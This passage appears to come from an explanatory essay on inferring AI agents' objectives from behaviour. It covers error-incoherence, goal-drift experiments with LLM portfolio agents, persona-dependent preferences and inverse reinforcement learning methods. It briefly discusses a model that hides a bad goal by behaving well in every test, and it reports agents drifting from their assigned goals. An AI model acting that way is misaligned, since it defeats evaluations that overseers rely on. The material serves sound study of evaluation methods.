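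Behavior can also vary without any error. A reader of the critical post pointed out that the best strategy in some games is to randomize. A good rock-paper-scissors player makes different moves in identical situations while pursuing a stable goal.

The finding about length could also be due to the questions rather than the model. On many questions, a short argument can support only one or two of the answers, while a longer one can make almost any of them look plausible. Answers from long runs would then vary more, whichever model was answering. Comparing long and short runs on the same question doesn't rule this out.

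The sharpest disagreement concerns a model that hides a bad goal. According to the post, the study rules this out by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein replies that such a model fits the framework easily as a case of bias, since it would consistently cause an outcome nobody wanted. But this is true only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its goal. If it behaves well in every test, its hidden goal adds neither bias nor variance to the results.

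Sohl-Dickstein stands by the study but concedes that the accompanying blog post was hasty, and he and his colleagues revised it. Another reply on behalf of the authors suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. It adds that they did not measure how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run are related. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* used "incoherence", which the later version changed to "error-incoherence".

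On model size, Sohl-Dickstein says that error-incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of three settings, the survey and the bowl. Results are mixed in the third, which uses actual language models. He calls the relationship with length extremely robust, and even according to the critical post, the study could have honestly reported it.

High error-incoherence on a task is good evidence that an agent is not steadily pursuing one wrong outcome there, but weak evidence that it has no goal. This is because variance includes every difference between runs, whether or not chance produced it. In the science and knowledge questions, for example, it includes the effect of changing the worked examples. Some of what looks like noise may therefore have a cause that an investigator can find.

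### Goals that weaken over a long task

An agent whose goal weakens during a task will act differently late in the task than it did early on, and it will look erratic if its actions are analyzed without regard to their order. Sorting the actions by time helps separate drift from random variation, because random errors are about as common at the end as at the start, whereas errors from drift become more common.

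In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first, gave the agent a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions. Each stock served either that goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following. The agent then received news stories and emails from stakeholders supporting the competing goal, but none ordered it to change.

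The drift score compares a run where the agent is left alone with one where it is under pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, its drift score is 0.2. Subtracting the undisturbed run removes mistakes the agent would have made anyway, which a bias–variance split does not do.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. A more forceful prompt, which called this the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly in every case. Because the agents drifted in both directions, an existing preference for one goal can't fully explain the drift. The higher scores for profit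 might reflect some preference for low emissions, or differences between the two sets of messages.

In a second experiment, agents had instructions to pursue profit temporarily as a means to an end, and then to return to cutting emissions. Most did worse after longer profit phases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with no drift in its purchases in 240 runs. But after 64 steps of pursuing profit, followed by pressure to continue, it often failed to sell the stocks it had already bought, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction.

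Arike and colleagues then altered the agents' histories to find the cause of the drift. They replaced the whole profit phase with a single repeated token (a word or piece of a word) of the same total length, and drift mostly disappeared, so distance from the instructions can't explain much of it. Next they erased the history but left the portfolio as it was, and a longer profit phase no longer led to more drift. Finally, they replaced the agents' own past outputs with meaningless sentences. The agents did worse when there were more of these sentences, as if they were copying the pattern. Arike and colleagues consider this result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

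If agents do copy their own past behavior, it is a little misleading to say that their goal weakens. The instructions are still just as clear, but the agent has a growing record of acting differently and tends to continue it. An investigator can check for this by clearing only the history and seeing whether the original behavior returns.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the portfolio experiment with models from 2025, plus GPT-4o mini for comparison. All the models except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. A model that shows almost no drift on its own can therefore still continue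 drift that another agent began. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model.

Some of this drift may be poor execution. When models took over after a long phase of pursuing the other goal, many spent new money on the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, but an agent with the right goal could also do this by carrying it out badly. Unclear instructions also played a part. GPT-5-mini drifted somewhat when the prompt didn't mention the stocks it already held, and stopped once the prompt did.

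In another test, Menon and colleagues had a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, as did Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned before acting. Across the models, almost every run followed one goal or the other completely. If half of a model's runs follow each goal, its average score makes it look as if it wavers between the two, though it doesn't waver in any single run.

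### Goals that depend on context

An agent may follow one consistent policy in some situations and a different one in others. To an observer who doesn't know what triggers the change, the mixture looks random. Suppose a shop tells its agent to refuse all discounts, and 200 customers ask for one. The agent refuses half of them. The observer then notices that 100 of the customers told a hard-luck story, and sorts the requests by whether they included one.

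| Requests | Refused | Bias² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 together | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 |
| 100 with a hard-luck story | 5% | 1.805 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 100 without one | 95% | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.1 |

When pooled, the refusals look like coin flips, with an error-incoherence of 0.5. Once the observer separates the requests by kind of customer, the average bias² is 0.905 and the average variance is only 0.095. The total error is still 1.0, but error-incoherence falls to 0.095. The other 0.405 of the original variance came from the difference between the two kinds of customer. An objective fitted to the pooled requests would describe an agent that doesn't care about discounts, which is wrong for both groups.

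As with Claudius's eagerness to please, more than one description fits the behavior. The agent may protect profit in one context and please the customer in the other, or it may have a single objective, to be generous to people in trouble. Seeing how the agent treats a customer who is clearly in trouble but doesn't tell a story about it would help the observer decide which.

A language model's behavior may also change because the model has shifted to a different character, not just because it responded to one detail. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, we can sensibly attribute goals to the character even where attributing them to the model itself is doubtful. They trace Claudius's promise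 to deliver in a blazer to the human characters that models often draw on when they simulate the Assistant. If so, the promise was a lapse into a different character and isn't evidence that Claudius had no stable goal. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact and doesn't identify what triggered the lapse.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that preferences change with the character. The researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. They fitted a utility to each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes, and then had the models choose again while playing other characters. The utilities of an "evil" character correlated at −0.15 with those of the default Assistant. Someone who mixed the two sets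 of choices would find very little consistency in which tasks were preferred.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict the Assistant's utilities. Its predictions also correlated weakly (+0.24) with the evil character's utilities, even though the two characters' utilities are negatively correlated. This suggests that the probe had not learned only what the Assistant likes. When they used the probe's direction to raise one task's standing in Gemma's internal activity and lower the other's, they could shift how often it picked a given task from about 5% to about 95% under each of six characters.

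The characters therefore seem to share part of the mechanism that represents preferences, but they prefer different things. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences underlying the characters and found no clear sign of one. If that holds more widely, averaging over characters won't reveal the model's "real" objective, and an investigator has to infer a separate objective for each character. But Gilg and colleagues mostly studied characters that a prompt had explicitly requested, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model could have goals of its own, apart from those of the character it plays.

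Outside an experiment, nobody labels the contexts, so an investigator can list features that might matter, such as the topic, the user's tone or the length of the conversation, and see whether any of them sorts the behavior into stable patterns. With enough features, some will appear to work by luck. If 20 irrelevant features each have a 5% chance of passing a statistical test, one will pass on average. A pattern found this way needs to appear again in new runs, preferably ones in which the investigator assigns the feature at random.

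It helps to vary the contexts deliberately from the start. To study how a model's character shifts during conversations, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses 20 invented users, five in each of four domains such as coding, with 20 conversation topics each. A design like this lets researchers compare domains, users and topics directly, because they know the context of every conversation in advance.

A useful record of Claudius's behavior would list every discount request with its date, what the customer said, and how much of the shop's history the model could see at the time. It would suggest drift if Claudius granted more discounts as each conversation grew longer, and switching if it granted them mainly to customers who pressed and refused everyone else. Any variation that remains after these comparisons may still have an unrecorded cause, but the investigator can reasonably start by treating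 it as random error.

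## Inferring an objective when the agent's errors are random

The simplest assumption about random errors is that an agent tends to choose the better action and errs less often when the difference in value between the actions is larger. An observer who accepts this can learn from the agent's mistakes as well as its successes. If the agent sometimes picks Y over X but almost never picks Z over X, it probably considers Z much worse than Y.

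*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced a now-standard method based on this assumption. The method assigns a probability to every candidate objective instead of choosing one.

### From candidate rewards to a posterior

The investigator starts by listing candidate reward functions and giving each a prior probability. For the shopkeeper who either holds her price or cuts it, the list might include her profit and a reward of 1 for every price cut.

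The next step is to calculate, for each candidate objective, the value Q\*(s, a), which is the total discounted reward the agent would expect from taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. With γ = 0.9, holding the price on a quiet day is worth $20 in profit and cutting it is worth $19.20, so a single cut costs a profit-seeker only 80 cents. A shopkeeper who simply likes price cuts gets a reward of 1 from each cut.

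The Boltzmann rule then turns these values into choice probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always taking the best action. With β = 1, the profit-seeker holds her price on 69% of days and the shopkeeper who likes price cuts holds on 27%.

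For each candidate objective, multiplying the probabilities of the observed actions gives the likelihood of the record. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times this likelihood.

Suppose an agent chooses between X and Y ten times and picks X seven times. One candidate objective values X at 1 unit more than Y, and another values Y at 1 unit more than X. With β = 1, each choice of X is e (about 2.7) times as likely under the first candidate as under the second, and each choice of Y is e times as likely under the second as under the first. The three choices of Y cancel three of the choices of X, which leaves a likelihood ratio of e⁴, or about 55, in favor of the first candidate. With β = 0.2, the same ten choices give a ratio of e^0.8, or about 2.2.

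The posterior also depends on which candidates are included. The table shows it with and without a third candidate that values X and Y equally, when all the candidates start out equally likely.

| Candidates | β | Prefers X | Indifferent | Prefers Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 | 98% | – | 2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 69% | – | 31% |
| Three | 1 | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| Three | 0.2 | 46% | 33% | 21% |

A reported 98% confidence that the agent prefers X would depend on the assumed β and on excluding indifference as a hypothesis. The calculation also assumes that the policy never changes, so the order of the choices doesn't affect the result. Seven X's followed by three Y's would give the same ratio of 55, so an investigator should check for drift first.

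With more than a few states, there are far too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir take a random walk through them that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The prior can include background knowledge, for example that most states have almost no reward and a few have a lot. They tested the method on simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. One agent stopped learning slightly before reaching the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Neither agent erred according to the Boltzmann rule, so the method can tolerate some misspecification.

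They keep a whole distribution over reward functions because behavior usually contains too little information to single one out. For a single estimate, they prefer the mean to the most probable reward function, because the posterior typically has several separate peaks. They also prove that pursuing the mean reward gives the best results, on average, for someone who has to act on the posterior. But the mean can be a poor description of what the agent wants. If the posterior is split evenly between "prefers X" and "prefers Y", the mean reward ranks X and Y equally, although the agent prefers one of them under either candidate.

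### Reliability and strength of preference

Suppose the agent keeps picking X 70% of the time over thousands of choices. The Boltzmann rule then requires

β × (reward of X − reward of Y) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

A difference of 1 with β = 0.85 satisfies this, and so does a difference of 10 with β = 0.085. A fairly reliable agent with a mild preference and an unreliable agent with a strong one therefore behave identically in this choice. Observing more choices between X and Y would give a more precise estimate of the product of β and the difference, but would never determine either one separately. The Thurstonian utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models have the same ambiguity, since doubling every mean and quadrupling every variance leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged.

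Software can still report an estimate of β, but only because the investigator has fixed the size of the rewards, perhaps without noticing. If the investigator defines the rewards of X and Y to differ by 1, the best estimate of β is 0.85. A low estimate may then mean either that the agent is careless or that it doesn't care much about the choice.

A second choice with known stakes would show the strength of one preference relative to another, though it still wouldn't give β on its own. Suppose the same agent picks the larger of two payments that differ by $1 in 60% of cases. Then β times the value of a dollar is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so getting X instead of Y is worth about $2.09 to the agent. This assumes that the agent is equally reliable in both choices, which might be false if, for example, it is more careful when choosing between payments.

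### Maximum causal entropy

The Boltzmann rule treats the agent as prone to slips now but values each action as if it would never slip again. The maximum causal entropy model removes this oddity. It assumes that the agent maximizes its expected reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, equal to a weight α times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice at each step. As Skalse and Abate set out, the resulting policy has the same form as the Boltzmann rule, with β = 1/α, but it replaces Q\* with "soft" values. In calculating these, the value of reaching a state is

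α ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α),

whereas ordinary values use the best action's value alone. The soft value is always at least as high as the best action's value, and the gap is largest when several actions are about equally good.

Suppose a traveler chooses between two routes, each with one change of trains. On the slower route, either of two connecting trains gets her there, and arriving is worth 10. On the faster route, the right connection is worth 10.5 and the wrong one 0. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational traveler compares 10.5 with 10 and takes the faster route 62% of the time. Under maximum causal entropy, the slower route is worth ln(e¹⁰ + e¹⁰) ≈ 10.69 and the faster one about 10.50, so she takes the faster route 45% of the time. An observer who saw only how often she took each route and applied the Boltzmann rule would wrongly conclude that she preferred the slower arrival.

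Skalse and Abate use a similar example to argue that the model may suit an agent with limited abilities, because such an agent would avoid plans that a single mistake can ruin. But the bonus depends on how many good options there are, even if they are practically identical. A hundred interchangeable connecting trains would add 4.6 to the value of the slower route, though a real traveler probably wouldn't care.

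"Causal" means that the entropy of each choice depends only on what the agent knows when it acts. Gleave and Toyer explain that an agent rewarded for the randomness of its whole history would also be rewarded for randomness in the world, so it would favor actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. The two versions are equivalent if every action has only one possible result.

Maximum causal entropy IRL normally returns one reward function, written as a weighted sum of features such as distance traveled. The algorithm computes the policy for its current weights and compares that policy's expected feature totals with those in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature whose total is higher in the demonstrations, and repeats until the totals match. Matching them is enough to imitate the demonstrator, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)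 notes that it does not uniquely determine the weights. According to Gleave and Toyer, Bayesian IRL handles this ambiguity better but is hard to scale beyond simple environments, while algorithms based on maximum causal entropy have learned from images and have controlled simulated robots.

### Recovering a known reward from a language model

A single reply to a prompt involves no planning, at least if we treat the whole reply as one action. The prompt is the state, and the reply's value is simply its reward. The difficulty is that the sum in the Boltzmann rule would have to cover every possible reply. Researchers avoid this by comparing replies in small sets. For two replies, the probability that the first is the preferred one is

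1 / (1 + exp(−β(R₁ − R₂))).

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used this formula to recover an objective they already knew. They trained several language models, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Then they gave each original model and its trained version the same prompts and collected pairs of continuations of about 20 tokens each. They treated the trained model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair.

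Their candidate rewards were weighted sums of the numbers in a text's embedding, which represents the text inside the model. They fixed β in advance, centered each weight's prior on zero, and approximated the posterior with a separate bell curve for each weight. They also split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

The inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for the larger Llama-3.1-8B. These results are better than they sound, because when both continuations are harmless, their toxicity doesn't indicate which model wrote them. The inferred reward also ranked a harmless text above a toxic one 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. In a second test, with a reward for helpfulness, the inferred reward got about 73% of pairs right for both models.

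Bou and colleagues then retrained the original model using the inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. Retraining is a harder test than predicting pairs because training pushes the model toward whatever text scores highest, including text unlike anything in the data.

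*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), a separate study by the same five researchers, modified standard IRL methods that return a single reward function. The modified methods focus on pairs that the current reward orders wrongly or scores almost equally. The study used 20,000 pairs for each family of models. Retraining with the resulting reward reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

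In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a related method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. They trained a network to pick out the trained model's reply when it was mixed with four from the original model. The network's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with the true rewards. When they retrained the original model on these scores, GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the first trained model 48% of the time, so the two were almost indistinguishable by this measure.

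These are good results, but they come from favorable conditions. In all three studies, the researchers had trained the models themselves, so they could check their answers against a known reward. They also looked only at single replies.

The design of the training also made the assumed error model close to correct. In the training that Bou and colleagues and Beigi and colleagues describe, a model receives reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. Ideally, this produces a model that gives each reply a probability proportional to the original model's probability multiplied by exp(R/penalty weight). For such a model, the two-reply formula above is exactly right. The experiments therefore show that the method works when an agent's randomness has roughly the assumed form, but the randomness of a person or Claudius may not. The inferred reward also describes only how training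 changed the model, so it reveals little about tendencies the original model already had.

### Why a confident answer can be wrong

Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of their posterior as evidence that the data resolve the ambiguity between reward functions. They measure its width by the log-determinant of the covariance, which falls as the posterior narrows. For Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of fitting the reward and −897 after five. Accuracy on pairs was about the same (76.0% and 75.2%), although the five-round reward ranked single texts better.

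The narrowing is weaker evidence than it looks, because in this kind of model each new pair makes the bell curves narrower or leaves them unchanged, apart from errors in the fitting, even if a coin flip decides which continuation counts as preferred. The change is also smaller than it appears from the numbers. If the reward has one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers that Llama-3.2-1B uses to represent text, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

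They also used the posterior to flag text on which the inferred reward might be unreliable. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward distinguished the affected outputs from normal ones fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.88 where guessing scores 0.5. The toxicity classifier's own score was barely better than guessing. The variance is therefore useful for detecting unfamiliar text. They report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a text's distance from the training data, but a high correlation is almost guaranteed. When the reward is a weighted sum, its variance is a kind of squared distance from the average text, so unusual text gets a high variance whether the inferred reward is right or wrong.

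Good predictions don't guarantee the right reward either. Patel and colleagues measured how far each inferred reward was from the true one, after removing differences in scale and starting point.

| Method | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Focus on failures, found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |
| Focus on failures, found with true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |

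The version that best distinguished toxic from non-toxic text was further from the true reward than the standard method. This can happen because telling the two classes apart requires only that the scores be in roughly the right order, while the distance measure also compares how far apart they are. This version is described in the paper's text as having the smallest distance, but the paper's table contradicts that.

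Patel and colleagues correctly prove that adding stricter requirements for difficult pairs shrinks the set of acceptable reward functions, but the true reward may be among those excluded. If two continuations are almost equally toxic, the true reward gives them almost equal scores, so requiring a wide gap between the scores will exclude it.

Retraining a model successfully doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct, because a model can recover the behavior without an explicit reward. Beigi and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies without first fitting a separate reward function. It reproduced the trained model slightly better, with a win rate of 49.6% against 48.1%. They say their method doesn't need to recover the exact reward used in training, only one that explains the change in behavior.

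More data can make the answer worse. Suppose an agent slightly prefers Y but tends to pick whichever option comes first, and the investigator always lists X first. If the agent picks X 70 times out of 100, the likelihood ratio in favor of "prefers X" with β = 1 is e⁴⁰, or more than 10¹⁷. The posterior is then extremely narrow and centered on the wrong answer. Missing features can have a similar effect. If a model's less toxic replies are also shorter, and the embedding captures length better than toxicity, the posterior may concentrate on a preference for short replies.

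### Agents that act over many steps

Claudius ran a shop for a month, so single replies don't represent its behavior well. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a simple form of the method to a language model that had to plan. The model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a text maze. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 runs, each a move left, right, up or down.

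They fitted a value directly to each state of the maze, as a weighted sum of the model's internal activity there, instead of computing values from a reward function. They assumed that the model picks moves by the Boltzmann rule, based on the value of the state each move leads to. The fitted values correctly predicted 45.2% of moves from states not used in the fitting, compared with 25% for guessing. When they made the model move without reasoning first, the figure was 29.2%. Changing β changed the scale of the fitted values, as expected from the trade-off between β and reward.

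Poor features don't fully explain the low accuracy. In a separate maze with four rooms, the same procedure predicted 45.4% of the model's own moves but 96.0% of the moves of a program that always took a shortest path. The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information to support a sensible set of values, but its moves didn't follow such values closely. Part of the gap must be chance, since the model chose its words partly at random. Misreading the maze doesn't explain every error, because in three cases the model walked into a wall but correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

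A plain description of the objective may work better than the fitted values. In an analysis of 95 runs, the move the model favored at various points in its reasoning lay on a shortest path 76.7% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 45.2%, because several moves can lie on a shortest path and the model could still switch to a different move. Even so, "reach the goal, with lapses" looks like a good first guess.

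Other recent work on multi-step tasks infers rewards to improve systems, not to find out what an agent was pursuing. *rePIRL* (2026) infers rewards for the steps of a model's reasoning, and *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) infers them from records of agents at work. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that the assumptions behind IRL are unlikely to hold for language model agents, and looks for signs of goals in their internal activity instead.

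The values that Okcu and colleagues fitted also aren't an objective in the sense an investigator needs. A square next to the goal has a high value because of where it leads, not because the agent wants to be there. If someone moved the goal, a reward for reaching it would still predict where the agent should head, while the old values would point to the old location. Their main analysis used a single fixed layout, so it can't show whether anything they inferred would still hold after the goal moved.

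## Finding which objectives the data cannot tell apart

An objective is identifiable if enough data could single it out, and watching an agent in one environment rarely achieves this. Even if an observer knows exactly how the agent turns its objective into actions, including its errors, and has watched it long enough to know its policy in every state, many reward functions will usually fit. Some differences between these functions are harmless, like measuring reward in cents instead of dollars, but others matter as soon as the agent's situation changes. The ambiguity is much worse if the observer doesn't know the agent's biases, which a later section covers.

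### Three changes to a reward function that leave behavior alone

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number c:

R₂ = c × R₁.

A perfect planner does the same things whether each sale is worth 1 or 100.

Potential shaping moves reward from one time to another. The observer picks any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state s. The reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ becomes

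R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters a state s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Discounting makes these two amounts equal, so they cancel along any path. Only the loss of Φ at the starting state remains, and it is the same for every path from there, so the comparison between plans doesn't change. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential.

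For example, suppose an agent at A can stay there or move to B, and from B it can go to a goal or back to A. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. The agent stays at the goal once it gets there. The discount factor is 0.9. The table shows how the rewards change if B has a potential of 5 and the other states have a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Change | Shaped reward |
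|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 0 | +0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |
| B → goal | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| B → A | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from A to the goal is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9 under the shaped one. Cycling between A and B is worth 0 under both, because 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. So an agent with either reward function goes straight to the goal. But someone who read the shaped rewards as the agent's preferences would conclude that it likes arriving at B and dislikes reaching the goal.

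The third change applies when an action can have several results. Skalse and Abate call it S′-redistribution, because it redistributes reward over the possible next states s′. It allows any change that keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where the sums run over next states. Suppose a shopkeeper advertises, and the next day is busy half the time and quiet half the time. She might get a reward of 2 from a busy day and 0 from a quiet one, or the other way round, or 1 in either case. All three average 1, so nothing she does will show whether she advertises to attract customers, to drive them away, or because she likes advertising. If a result never happens, its reward can be any number at all.

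### What each behavioral model leaves open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes to the objective an observer cannot detect under three standard behavioral models, assuming that the model is correct and the observer knows the agent's whole policy.

| Behavioral model | Scaling | Shaping | Redistribution | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality, β known | Ruled out | Open | Open | Ruled out |
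| Maximum causal entropy, α known | Ruled out | Open | Open | Ruled out |
| Perfect optimality | Open | Open | Open | Many open |

Under the two noisy models, an observer who knows β can tell a set of rewards from a scaled copy, because doubling the rewards while β stays fixed makes the agent noticeably more reliable. If β is unknown, the observer can't tell them apart, as with the agent that picks X over Y 70% of the time.

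Perfect optimality leaves the most open because a perfect agent shows only which actions are best. Formally, the observer can assign any new value ψ(s) to each state and then choose any rewards for which

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. In the example, being at A is worth 0.9. Staying there for one step and then setting off is worth 0.81 plus whatever reward the agent gets for staying. That reward could be 0.05 or −1,000, or anything else below 0.09, and a perfect agent would still leave at once.

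A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would reveal more about its objective. It would leave A 51% of the time if the reward for staying were 0.05, 52% if it were 0, and 75% if it were −1. But what the observer infers is only as reliable as their model of the agent's errors, because a 1-point difference in how often the agent leaves is all that distinguishes a reward of 0.05 from one of 0.

For perfect agents, the result in the table assumes that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. If an agent always takes the same one of two equally good routes, an observer can't tell whether it prefers that route. Skalse and Abate show that the observer then can't even recover the full set of optimal policies.

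### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, in a given environment, if and only if they differ by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Under either noisy model, every reward function that fits the data therefore ranks all policies as the true one does, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. Under perfect optimality, the observer can identify the best policies but generally not the order of the rest, which is enough to copy the agent but not to tell which of two failures it would consider worse.

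The original and shaped rewards lead to different behavior when the discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5. With the original reward, the agent still goes to the goal, which is now worth 0.5 from A, while cycling between A and B is still worth nothing. With the shaped reward, going to the goal is worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5. Each round trip between A and B is now worth 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2, because the discounted penalty for leaving B no longer cancels the bonus for entering it. Cycling forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 2.67, which is more than going to the goal, so the agent with the shaped reward never reaches it.

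If the potential is large, a small change in the discount factor is enough to change the agent's behavior. With a potential of 24 at B, the rewards become 21.6 for moving to B, −23 for reaching the goal and −24 for going back. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent again behaves exactly as before. At 0.89, cycling is worth about 1.15 and going to the goal 1.13, so the agent cycles.

An experimenter can't easily make an agent less patient, but can get the same effect on its choices by adding a chance that the game ends after each move. If that chance is 4/9, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 should plan as if its discount factor were 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

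Redistribution causes similar problems when the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action) change. If a better advertisement makes the next day busy 90% of the time, the shopkeeper's three possible reward functions no longer agree and instead assign values of 1.8, 0.2 and 1 to advertising.

Skalse and Abate give a starker example, in which an agent moves around a grid with a slippery floor. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any step that ends farther right, while another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for a diagonal step to the right. Steps to the left get the opposite rewards. On the slippery floor, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under both. If the floor were dry, so that the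 agent always landed where it aimed, it would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

They prove that this can happen after any change in the dynamics, even a tiny one in a single state. For every policy that one of the standard models can produce, some pair of reward functions fits it equally well but ranks policies as differently as possible in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

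These are worst cases, and they don't show that inferred rewards usually fail in new environments. Most people would find it odd to suppose that an agent gets −23 for reaching a place it always goes to, and an observer can exclude such rewards by assumption. If the observer assumes that only one transition has a reward, for instance, shaping is impossible, and only the original reward in the example fits. If the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, no two of them differ by redistribution alone, although they can still differ by a version of shaping that averages over next states. But as Skalse and Abate point out, such restrictions help only if the agent's true reward function satisfies them, and behavior in the old environment can't confirm that. It seems better to collect data that would distinguish the possible rewards.

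### Watching the same agent in several environments

If two reward functions predict different behavior in a new environment, watching the agent there can show which one is wrong. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) builds a method on this idea and distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability concerns only the units and zero point of the reward, and experiments cannot remove it and do not need to. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions lead to the same behavior in every environment the observer has tried but would lead to different behavior in some other environment.

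In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y on the way. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent turns out to value y as well. In a further maze, it prefers y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.8, and ignoring rewards along the way, this would make y worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about a fifth.

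Amin and Singh show how precisely an experimenter who can arrange any dynamics can infer an agent's reward. They assume that the agent is always optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. The chosen states are paired again until only the best one is left, and a similar procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then scales the rewards so that the best state is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there for good and a lottery between the best state and the worst. If it accepts a 75% chance of the best state but refuses a 50% chance, the state is worth between 0.5 and 0.75, and each further choice halves the range.

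Because each environment can contain many of these choices at once, the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the error allowed. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, 7 rounds would find the best state, 7 the worst, and 7 more would place all the others, or 21 environments in total. The result is the whole reward function, up to scale and a constant. (An agent that is indifferent to everything is an exception, since it could behave in any way.)

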